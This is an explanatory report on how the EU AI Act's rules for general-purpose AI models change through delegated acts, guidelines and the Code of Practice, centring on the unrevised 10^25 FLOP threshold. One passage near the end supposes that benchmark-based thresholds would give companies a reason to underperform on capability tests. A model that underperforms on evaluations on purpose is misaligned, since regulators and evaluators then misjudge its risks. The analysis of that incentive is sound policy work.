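# How the EU AI Act Updates Its Technical Rules: Delegated Acts, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Late Harmonised Standards

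## What the AI Act requires and which parts can be changed without a new law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then agreed on a final text, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers any company that sells AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties take effect in stages, the last on 2 August 2028.

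AI changes in months and an EU law takes years to write, so lawmakers kept many duties general and left the technical detail to instruments below the law. Some of these are binding acts that the Commission adopts itself, while others are voluntary, such as technical standards, a code of practice for AI developers and official guidance. These instruments differ in which requirements they can change, and the requirements for how AI companies test their most capable models are among the hardest to change this way.

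### Two regimes in one law

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, describes two sets of rules in the Act. One sets duties for AI systems in use based on the risks they pose, and the other sets duties for the underlying models based on their capabilities.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and leaves most ordinary software unregulated. High-risk systems come just below the banned practices. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives as examples tools that score exams, sort CVs or decide who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The provider of such a system (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It shows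 compliance through a conformity assessment, a procedure that lawmakers took from EU product-safety law, where it is the basis for the CE mark on toys and lifts.

The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a test under this regime can measure how well a CV sorter, for example, does its job. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models, have no such purpose, because they can do a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies build them into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on GPAI models, and Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine GPAI providers since 2 August 2026. The older high-risk rules were postponed this year and will start on 2 December 2027 for the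 uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The GPAI chapter divides models into two tiers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model is in the upper tier, "GPAI models with systemic risk". A model enters that tier when it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computing work). The Commission can also designate a model by decision. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the condition, and may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents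 no systemic risk.

Under Article 55, upper-tier providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure against attack. Article 55(1)(a) requires them to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. This wording comes from the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in July, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

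That is nearly all the law on how to test the most capable models. Article 55 does not specify a test, a pass mark or how much elicitation a provider must do. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and time, to bring out everything a model can do. The wording also contains a tension, because agreeing a standardised protocol takes time, while the state of the art is whatever the best evaluators are doing now. Article 55 does not say who sets the standard or whose practice counts as the state of the art.

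It is also unclear when the duty to assess risks begins. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release from the Act's scope, but Article 55(1)(b) requires a model's provider to assess risks that stem from its development.

### The instruments, in order of legal force

In the table below, the AI Office is the Commission department that supervises GPAI models. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations, and CENELEC covers electrical technology.

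| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can block it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending law | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Parliament or Council | Yes |
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting experts from each member state | Parliament or Council, by objecting in time | Yes |
| Implementing act | The Commission | A committee of member states, by qualified majority | Yes |
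| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies, in the vote; the Commission, by declining to cite it | No, but following it creates a presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts and providers, under the AI Office | The Commission, by finding it inadequate; each provider, for itself, by not signing | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
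| Guidelines | The Commission | Nobody in advance; the Court of Justice can reject the reading later | No |

Only an amending law can change anything in the Act. The only one so far is the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The EU adopted it through the ordinary legislative procedure, as it did the Act itself.

A delegated act can also change parts of a law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and Council give the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law, but they must define the aim, content, scope and duration of that power in the law itself. The Commission can therefore use delegated acts to update the AI Act only where a specific article of the Act gives it that power.

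Article 97 of the Act, reprinted as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, governs how the Commission uses these powers. The Commission consults experts whom the member states designate, adopts the act, and notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. An objection from either blocks the act, but neither can amend it. Parliament needs a majority of its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. On paper, a delegated act therefore needs at most six months once the Commission has adopted it, but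 Article 97 does not limit how long the Commission can take to adopt it.

Implementing acts are narrower. They help apply existing rules uniformly and cannot change the text of the law. Parliament cannot veto them, but a committee of member states controls them through the examination procedure. If a qualified majority of the committee votes against a draft, the Commission cannot adopt it, though it may turn to an appeal committee. Under Article 60, for example, the Commission must use an implementing act to set out what a plan for testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions has to contain.

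Standards and codes are voluntary, but under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) a GPAI provider that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard appears, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but this gives them less assurance because the Commission remains free to judge the individual case. The presumption is not yet available for GPAI models because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and was pointing providers to the Code instead.

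The European Commission publishes guidelines to explain to companies how it interprets the law. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines on GPAI models cover, among other things, who counts as the provider when several companies develop a model together and what counts as placing a model on the market. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they carry weight because the Commission also enforces the GPAI chapter.

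### Who falls under the rules, and how they must test

Four provisions of the GPAI chapter let the Commission adopt delegated acts. Under Article 51(3), it can amend the thresholds for the upper tier, including the 10^25 FLOP figure, and supplement the benchmarks and indicators of high-impact capability. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated version, states that the Commission "shall" do this "when necessary", which is closer to a duty than an option. Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models.

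The other two provisions concern documentation. Under Article 53(5), the Commission can set how providers measure and calculate certain figures, chiefly training compute and energy use, so that the figures are comparable. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document for the authorities and for downstream companies. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows both powers unchanged after the Omnibus.

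The Commission has no power to amend Article 55 by delegated act. None of the article's three paragraphs grants one, and Article 97 omits it from all three of its lists of delegated powers, which cover their duration, their revocation and the right to object. Holistic AI's *Article 55*, a compliance firm's copy of the provision, shows that the text has not changed since adoption. Parliament and Council had the chance to add Article 55, which covers the evaluation of GPAI models, when they amended Article 97 in 2026, but they added only Articles 2(13) and 30(2). Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit the requirements for high-risk systems because other product law already protects people equally well.

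Two of the existing powers relate to testing but do not cover how providers must test their models. The benchmarks in Article 51(3) are tests of what a model can do, so a delegated act that added one might well lead providers to run it. But the result would determine only whether the model belongs in the upper tier, not how thoroughly the provider must then test whether it can, for example, help with a cyberattack.

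Annex XI gives the Commission a little more room. Because the documentation has to describe testing and its results, the Commission could probably use Article 53(6) to make providers report how much time and tooling went into each evaluation. That would make weak testing easier to spot, but a provider that reported it accurately would still have met the documentation duty. The AI Office would have to argue from Article 55 itself that the testing fell short.

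To change the content of the evaluation duty, the EU has to amend the law or work through the voluntary instruments. As a back-up, the Commission may use implementing acts in two cases. It may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules, when adequate standards are missing, and it may set common rules when a code of practice fails or proves inadequate.

This design is defensible. Because Article 55 refers to the state of the art, the duty changes whenever evaluation practice does, without any amendment. A fixed list of tests that the Commission could update by delegated act might have worked less well over time, since providers would have had good reason to run only the listed tests.

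The Act's open wording is a weakness when a provider and the AI Office disagree. If no current document defines the state of the art, each side can argue for its own definition, and a provider that followed the last agreed text has a respectable defence even if evaluators have since adopted newer methods. The wording is therefore only as effective as the documents that give it content and the AI Office's willingness to hold providers to more than those documents require.

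### Why a treaty drafter would look here, and what to measure

An AI treaty that obliged its parties to test advanced models would face the same problem as the AI Act, because the duty to test could stay unchanged for decades but the testing protocol could not. The usual solution is to put the protocol in an annex that can be amended without fresh ratification by every party. Drafters have few AI precedents, and the EU's is the closest. Its 27 states share a binding duty to evaluate, the technical content is set at a lower level, and the largest developers have been subject to the arrangement since August 2025. The EU also has advantages that most treaty bodies lack, including a permanent executive that drafts the rules, majority voting and a court. Where the EU has been slow, a treaty with more parties and fewer staff has reason to expect longer delays, unless its drafters grant powers that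 the AI Act withholds.

The EU instruments can be compared by how long a recognised need for change takes to produce a rule in force, and by whether the changed rule alters what evaluators must do. The time starts when the Commission, the lawmakers or a standards body first publicly acknowledges that a rule is missing, late or out of date, or when an official deadline for it passes. It ends on the day the new rule takes legal effect or, for a voluntary instrument, the day providers can rely on it. Where no rule has arrived, the time is still being counted in early December 2026.

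The Digital Omnibus shows why both are necessary. The Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the law entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, which is quick for an EU regulation. But the change was needed partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late, and it came about fifteen months after their first deadline passed in April 2025. On testing, the Omnibus moved the dates on which high-risk providers must comply but did not change the evaluation duty for GPAI models.

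## The 10^25 FLOP threshold and the delegated act that has not come

The Commission has had the power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but it has kept the figure that negotiators agreed in 2023. The threshold largely determines who must evaluate their models under Article 55. If it is out of date, that duty falls on the wrong set of models.

### How a model enters the upper tier

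The legal test for the upper tier is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. Under Article 51(1)(a), a GPAI model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Evaluators should establish this with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but Article 51 specifies no benchmark or pass mark.

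Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not have to prove what the model can do, and the provider has to argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk category. A model trained with less compute can still belong in that category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider then has to notify the Commission too.

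The case for using compute as the shortcut is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that training compute correlates with both capability and cost, so a threshold concentrates the rules on the best-funded developers. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. The most useful advantage for a regulator is that a company can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark.

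Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when a model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For a large training run, the second date can come months before the first. The Commission's help desk answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* dates the duty from when a provider knows that it is developing such a model. Because the law leaves open how certain a company has to be that it will cross the threshold, Erben and colleagues proposed a firmer trigger, the moment a company commits resources to the main training run.

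A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can still argue that the model presents no systemic risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider submits its arguments with its notification, and the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission finds them insufficient. The argument is fair for a model that is now well behind the best, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. But the provider has to make the argument for each model, and the Commission has to assess it each time.

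The Commission can also designate a model for the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model because it is unusually capable or because many European businesses use it.

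A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the upper tier, while protecting trade secrets.

Designation can start with the Commission or with a warning from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it. Verdict, a business news site, reported in August 2026 that the new panel has 60 members and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist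 at the University of Oxford, is the Lead Scientific Adviser.

The Act can correct the threshold's errors for individual models. Designation can bring in a capable model below the threshold, and a successful rebuttal can exclude a harmless one above it. Both are slow and take staff time, which is tolerable for a handful of unusual models. If the threshold misclassifies dozens of models, the Commission needs to change it.

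### How quickly a delegated act could take effect

A delegated act on the threshold could probably take effect about six months after the Commission published a draft. The Commission consults national experts on such drafts and normally opens them to four weeks of public comment. Its guidelines on GPAI models give a rough idea of how long this stage takes. The Commission held a public consultation on them from 22 April to 22 May 2025, presented a revised version to the AI Board (where the member states are represented) on 30 June, and published the final text on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened. A delegated act is more formal than a guideline, so this stage would probably take longer.

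The objection period brings the total to about six months, or nine if it is extended. If both institutions waived their right to object, four months might be enough. Drafting before publication takes additional time, but changing one number should not require much drafting if the Commission has already decided on the new number.

The formal procedure is therefore fast. If the Commission had published a draft at the end of July 2025, when the press first reported that it was planning an update, a new figure could have become law by late January 2026, or by late April with the extension. Both dates fall before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers.

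Nothing obliges the Commission to start updating the threshold by a given date. The only deadlines in the European Commission's amended text of *Article 97* concern the delegation itself, whose first period ends on 1 August 2029. The Commission has to report on the delegation nine months earlier, by about the start of November 2028, and Parliament or the Council can oppose renewal until three months before the period ends. Article 51(3) leaves the Commission to judge when a new threshold is "necessary". Parliament, the Council or a member state could in principle take the Commission to the Court of Justice for failing to act, but a court would be reluctant to decide that a particular number of FLOP had become untenable.

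### The record since 2023

Lawmakers expected the 10^25 FLOP threshold to change. The recital that explains it, reprinted in *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls for an initial threshold that is later adjusted to reflect "technological and industrial changes" and supplemented with benchmarks. It also calls for the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society. The European Commission explained in a set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. The Commission added that this group could change as the state of the art moves and society adapts.

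The first sign of an update came on 30 July 2025, three days before the GPAI duties began to apply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission wanted to keep the threshold separate from its broader plans to simplify EU digital law.

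The Commission left the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus it proposed on 19 November 2025. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) quoted the trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complaining that the Commission had missed an opportunity to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The complaint was a little unfair procedurally, since the Commission could raise the figure by delegated act, without an amending law. But no delegated act followed.

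In February 2026 an internal Commission document listed the secondary rules under the Act that it would work on that year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had moved down the list, among other items, the criteria for designating models with systemic risk and a method for estimating energy consumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same document, includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The top priority was an implementing act on procedures for enforcing the GPAI rules, which the Commission needed before it could start imposing fines in August.

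In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The Omnibus became law in July without changing Article 51. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act.

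In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and pointed to the recommendations of the 60-member scientific panel, according to the Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). The panel may well be useful, but expert advice does not change the number in Article 51(2). The Commission already had such advice, having published six external studies on classifying GPAI models in October 2025, including the JRC study on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

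The delay is sixteen months so far, counting from MLex's first report. This is debatable, because a press report about a planned briefing is a weaker starting point than a public statement that the rule is out of date. The delay is a little over fourteen months if counted from the AI Board meeting in September 2025. Either way, it is more than twice the six months that the procedure itself would probably take.

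The workload in early 2026 must explain some of this. A small department that had to be ready to fine the world's largest AI companies by August had good reason to write the enforcement procedure first. The harder problem, which more staff would not solve, is deciding what the threshold should track, because the two obvious answers would move the number in opposite directions.

### Two meanings of "up to date"

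Suppose first that the threshold should always mark the frontier, meaning the models trained with the most compute. If the compute used for frontier models grows by a factor of *g* each year, a threshold that was right at the start should be 10^25 × *g*^*t* after *t* years.

Now suppose the threshold should mark a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best models in 2023. Better architectures, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level. If that compute falls by a factor of *a* each year, the threshold should fall to 10^25 / *a*^*t* after *t* years.

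The table uses *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, counting from December 2023, when Parliament and Council reached political agreement. Both values are round numbers close to 2024 estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI.

| December | To mark the frontier (FLOP) | To mark 2023's best capabilities (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
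| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 2027 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After three years the first figure is 125 times the original and the second is one twenty-seventh of it, so they differ by a factor of 3,375. Both rates are uncertain, because training compute may be growing more slowly now that developers spend more of their compute on running models, and algorithmic progress is hard to measure. But even with *g* = 4 and *a* = 2, the two figures for December 2026 are 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^24, about 500 times apart. No plausible pair of rates makes 10^25 correct on either reading unless both trends have nearly stopped.

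The Act's wording does not fully settle which reading is right. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models pass the threshold and the natural response is to raise it. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. The rest of the text favours a threshold that follows the frontier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and any amendment is meant for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art".

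The problem with the frontier reading is that the reasons for worrying about these models mostly don't depend on how they compare with other models. A model that can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack can still do so after a better model comes out. The Commission tried to answer this in 2024 with its remark about society adapting, since defenders do patch software and institutions do learn. Whether they adapt fast enough to justify a fivefold rise every year is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between phishing emails and biological weapons.

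At fivefold annual growth, training compute at the frontier rises by a factor of about 2.2 in six months and 3.3 in nine. Even if the Commission chose the perfect threshold when it published a draft delegated act, the figure would be out of date by at least that much when the act took effect. The Commission could set the threshold for where it expects the frontier to be, or write a schedule of rising thresholds into the act. Article 51(3) refers to amending the thresholds and does not obviously rule out a schedule, though Parliament might object to one that ran for many years without review.

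### Who wants which change

The governments and companies pushing for a higher threshold have an interest in the outcome. France and Germany want to spare their own developers, and CCIA represents some of the largest technology companies in the world. But a higher threshold also has independent support. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to single out the ten to twenty most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it harder every year to track a fixed capability level through compute. The present figure is far too low for that purpose, since Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and MLex expected tens more during 2026.

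A narrower tier would let the AI Office focus on the models most likely to show new and dangerous abilities, and would also release many companies from the upper-tier duties. Losing those duties would matter little for an ordinary model, but could matter considerably for one that is a year behind the frontier and good at finding security holes. The Commission would have to be ready to designate such a model individually, but in February 2026 it postponed work on the criteria for doing so.

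The right-hand column of the table supports lowering the threshold, but none of the governments and trade groups that have lobbied the Commission is asking for that. The technical premise is widely shared. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) observe that distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one), fine-tuning and specialised small models all weaken the link between compute and risk. They conclude that compute is a poor measure and, understandably, do not propose a smaller number. A threshold near 4 × 10^23 FLOP would cover ordinary commercial models from companies of modest size, most of which have no dangerous abilities, and designation is a better tool for the few that do.

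The Commission could also leave the threshold alone, as it has done in practice without publicly arguing for it. The best argument for this is predictability, because companies plan large training runs long in advance, and a threshold that moved every year would make it hard for them to know whether they were building a regulated model. A threshold that is too low also does less harm than one that is too high, since the first creates some unnecessary paperwork for a provider, who can ask for an exemption, while the second may leave a dangerous model unevaluated until somebody notices. This reasoning is sound for a while, but it weakens as the number of misclassified models grows, because each exemption request takes staff time away from supervising the models that matter.

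According to MLex's summary, Bengio supports both a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure in Article 52(2), but it is meant to succeed only in exceptional cases, so he and the other experts presumably want one that is easier to use. An easier procedure would make a low threshold much less burdensome for providers.

Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to reconsider using compute at all, both for the upper tier and for deciding what counts as a GPAI model. Amazon and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the paper represents only its authors' views. Erben and colleagues defend compute but concede some of the same problems. They write that models such as OpenAI's o1 get part of their ability from the compute they use while answering, which the training figure leaves out. Training on data generated by other models also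 raises the question of whose compute counts. They say they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier.

The obvious replacement is a set of capability benchmarks, which Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add. The other JRC studies explore this, and one also considers a model's reach among users as a criterion. But benchmarks need a finished or nearly finished model, so they cannot give the early notice that compute gives. And if test scores determine whether a company falls under the stricter rules, the company has a reason not to try hard on the tests. That would worsen the poor elicitation that evaluators already struggle with.

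On balance, the best option seems to be raising the threshold, keeping compute as a first filter and using benchmarks to identify capable models below it. This fits the text of the Act, and the scientists the Commission consulted recommend something similar. But it depends on the Commission being willing to designate those models, and without that, a higher threshold would be deregulation.

### What the July 2025 guidelines settled instead

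While the threshold for the upper tier did not change, the Commission set a different compute figure in less than three months. The Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no way to measure either. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or make images or video from text.

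The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP figure from a recital in the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training a model of about that size typically takes 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is only a starting point. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is one if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

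The consultation draft had proposed a lower figure, which the Commission raised after concluding that the smaller models among its reference examples came from universities and non-profit groups doing research, and so were poor examples of what the Act should cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, found that the Commission's position had changed on several points. The Commission has not made a similar adjustment to the 10^25 figure.

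The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. If every company that fine-tuned a model became its provider, thousands of firms would face the GPAI duties. The Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the original compute. Another of the JRC studies proposed judging modified models by how much their behaviour changes, which is closer to what matters but much harder to check.

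Upper-tier providers must assess risks throughout a model's life cycle, but Articles 2(8) and 55 leave unclear when that duty begins. The Commission reads the life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run and treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, which partly settles the question.

The Act gives no figure on any of these points, so the Commission could do all this by guideline, as an interpretation of the law. Article 51(2) does set the 10^25 threshold, and no guideline can override it. Guidelines also carry less legal weight, and a company can challenge the 10^23 criterion in court. But the Commission can revise its guidelines at any time without waiting for Parliament or the Council, and it has promised to do so as technology and the market develop.

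Guidelines can affect the upper threshold in one way, by defining what counts toward the "cumulative" training compute in Article 51(2). Erben and colleagues suggested counting everything that contributes directly to the final model's parameters, with specific exclusions, and the annex to the Commission's guidelines sets out what providers should estimate and how. A broader or narrower count moves some models across the threshold without changing the number itself. That might shift the effective threshold by a small factor, which is little help when the frontier has moved by a factor of a hundred.

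## The Code of Practice: how it was written and how its reading has changed since

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in some detail how providers can meet the Article 55 duties, which no delegated act can change. Independent experts wrote it in about nine months, which is fast for the EU, but they still missed the Act's deadline. Nobody has amended the text since July 2025, but the AI Office has worked with the signatories on how to interpret it.

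### What Article 56 provides

Codes of practice were added to the AI Act late, and neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for them before the final negotiations. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed untested binding rules for large models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. The codes of practice in the final text seem to have grown out of that paper.

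Article 56, which Holistic AI's *Article 56* reprints as amended, makes the AI Office responsible for getting a code written. The AI Office may invite all GPAI providers and the national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, academics, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process", a weaker role on paper. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the ways to assess and manage them. The article does not specify who writes the code, and the AI Office gave that job to independent experts.

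The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, three months before the GPAI duties began to apply. If nobody could finish one by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules through an implementing act. This gave providers a good reason to cooperate, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules. But this fallback offered little protection against delay, because the Commission would have had to draft the act and take it through a committee of member states after the duties had started.

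The Commission probably still has the power to replace the Code with binding common rules. The Act sets a deadline of 2 August 2025 for finishing a code but none for finding one inadequate. If the AI Office concluded in 2027 that the Code no longer covered the Article 55 duties, the Commission could arguably use this power. That would be the most direct way to put detailed testing requirements into EU law without amending the Act, but the Commission has not publicly suggested it.

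Lawmakers removed a second power in July 2026. The 2024 wording, reprinted on the privacy-law site RGPD as *Article 56*, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act never explained that phrase. On the strongest reading, following the Code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. In March 2025 the Commission's drafting page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still listed approval by implementing act as a possible last step, but the Commission never took it.

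Parliament and the Council justified the change in recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so approving them by implementing act was not strictly necessary. The Commission can no longer extend the Code to a company that stays outside it, but the change also helps keep the rules current. If the Commission had given the July 2025 text general validity, it would probably have needed a new implementing act for every revision.

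The same amendment made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is good enough, a task the AI Office and the AI Board used to share. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publish the result. Member states now advise rather than jointly assess, which should make it easier to approve a revised text.

Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate, "as appropriate", the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as standards emerge. It sets no interval for reviews and specifies no event that would trigger one.

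### What a signature gives a provider

Signing the Code gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard would. According to the objectives of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can find that a provider followed the Code faithfully and still breached Article 55.

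The practical benefit of signing is more predictable enforcement. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, so a company knows in advance which measures the AI Office can check its conduct against. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A provider that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Although the Code is voluntary, the AI Office can therefore still measure a company that refuses to sign against it, so an out-of-date Code is a problem for non-signatories too.

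Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code. Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, whether or not they signed.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, so a company that dislikes how the AI Office reads a measure can leave and argue its own case under Article 55. Leaving would be public and would invite closer scrutiny, so few large companies are likely to do it over a small disagreement. But the AI Office has to consider that possibility whenever it wants to read the Code strictly.

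### How the drafting went

The AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The consultation drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September. The Commission said in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that it expected the final version of the Code in April 2025.

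Participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, technical measures against it, and how companies should govern it internally. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. In each round they published a draft, discussed it with the working groups and collected written comments. Model providers had seats in the plenary and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs also briefed the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament.

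| Version | Published | Form | What the Commission expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | Final Code in April 2025 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with commitments, measures and sample performance indicators | Third draft in the week of 17 February |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents, 18 commitments | Final Code in May |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, 40 measures | Review within two years |

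The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the second only five weeks after the first, as the Commission reported in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants then had until 15 January, with Christmas in between, to comment on a text that had nearly doubled in length. The third draft came about three weeks late. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission still expected to have the final Code in May, which would at best only just meet the legal deadline.

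The final version came out on 10 July 2025, 69 days after that deadline. The volume of comments must explain part of the delay. The Commission's final count was more than 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions, which is more than 120 submissions for each of the thirteen experts. After the third draft, the chairs also took another round of written and oral comments, which the original plan had not clearly provided for.

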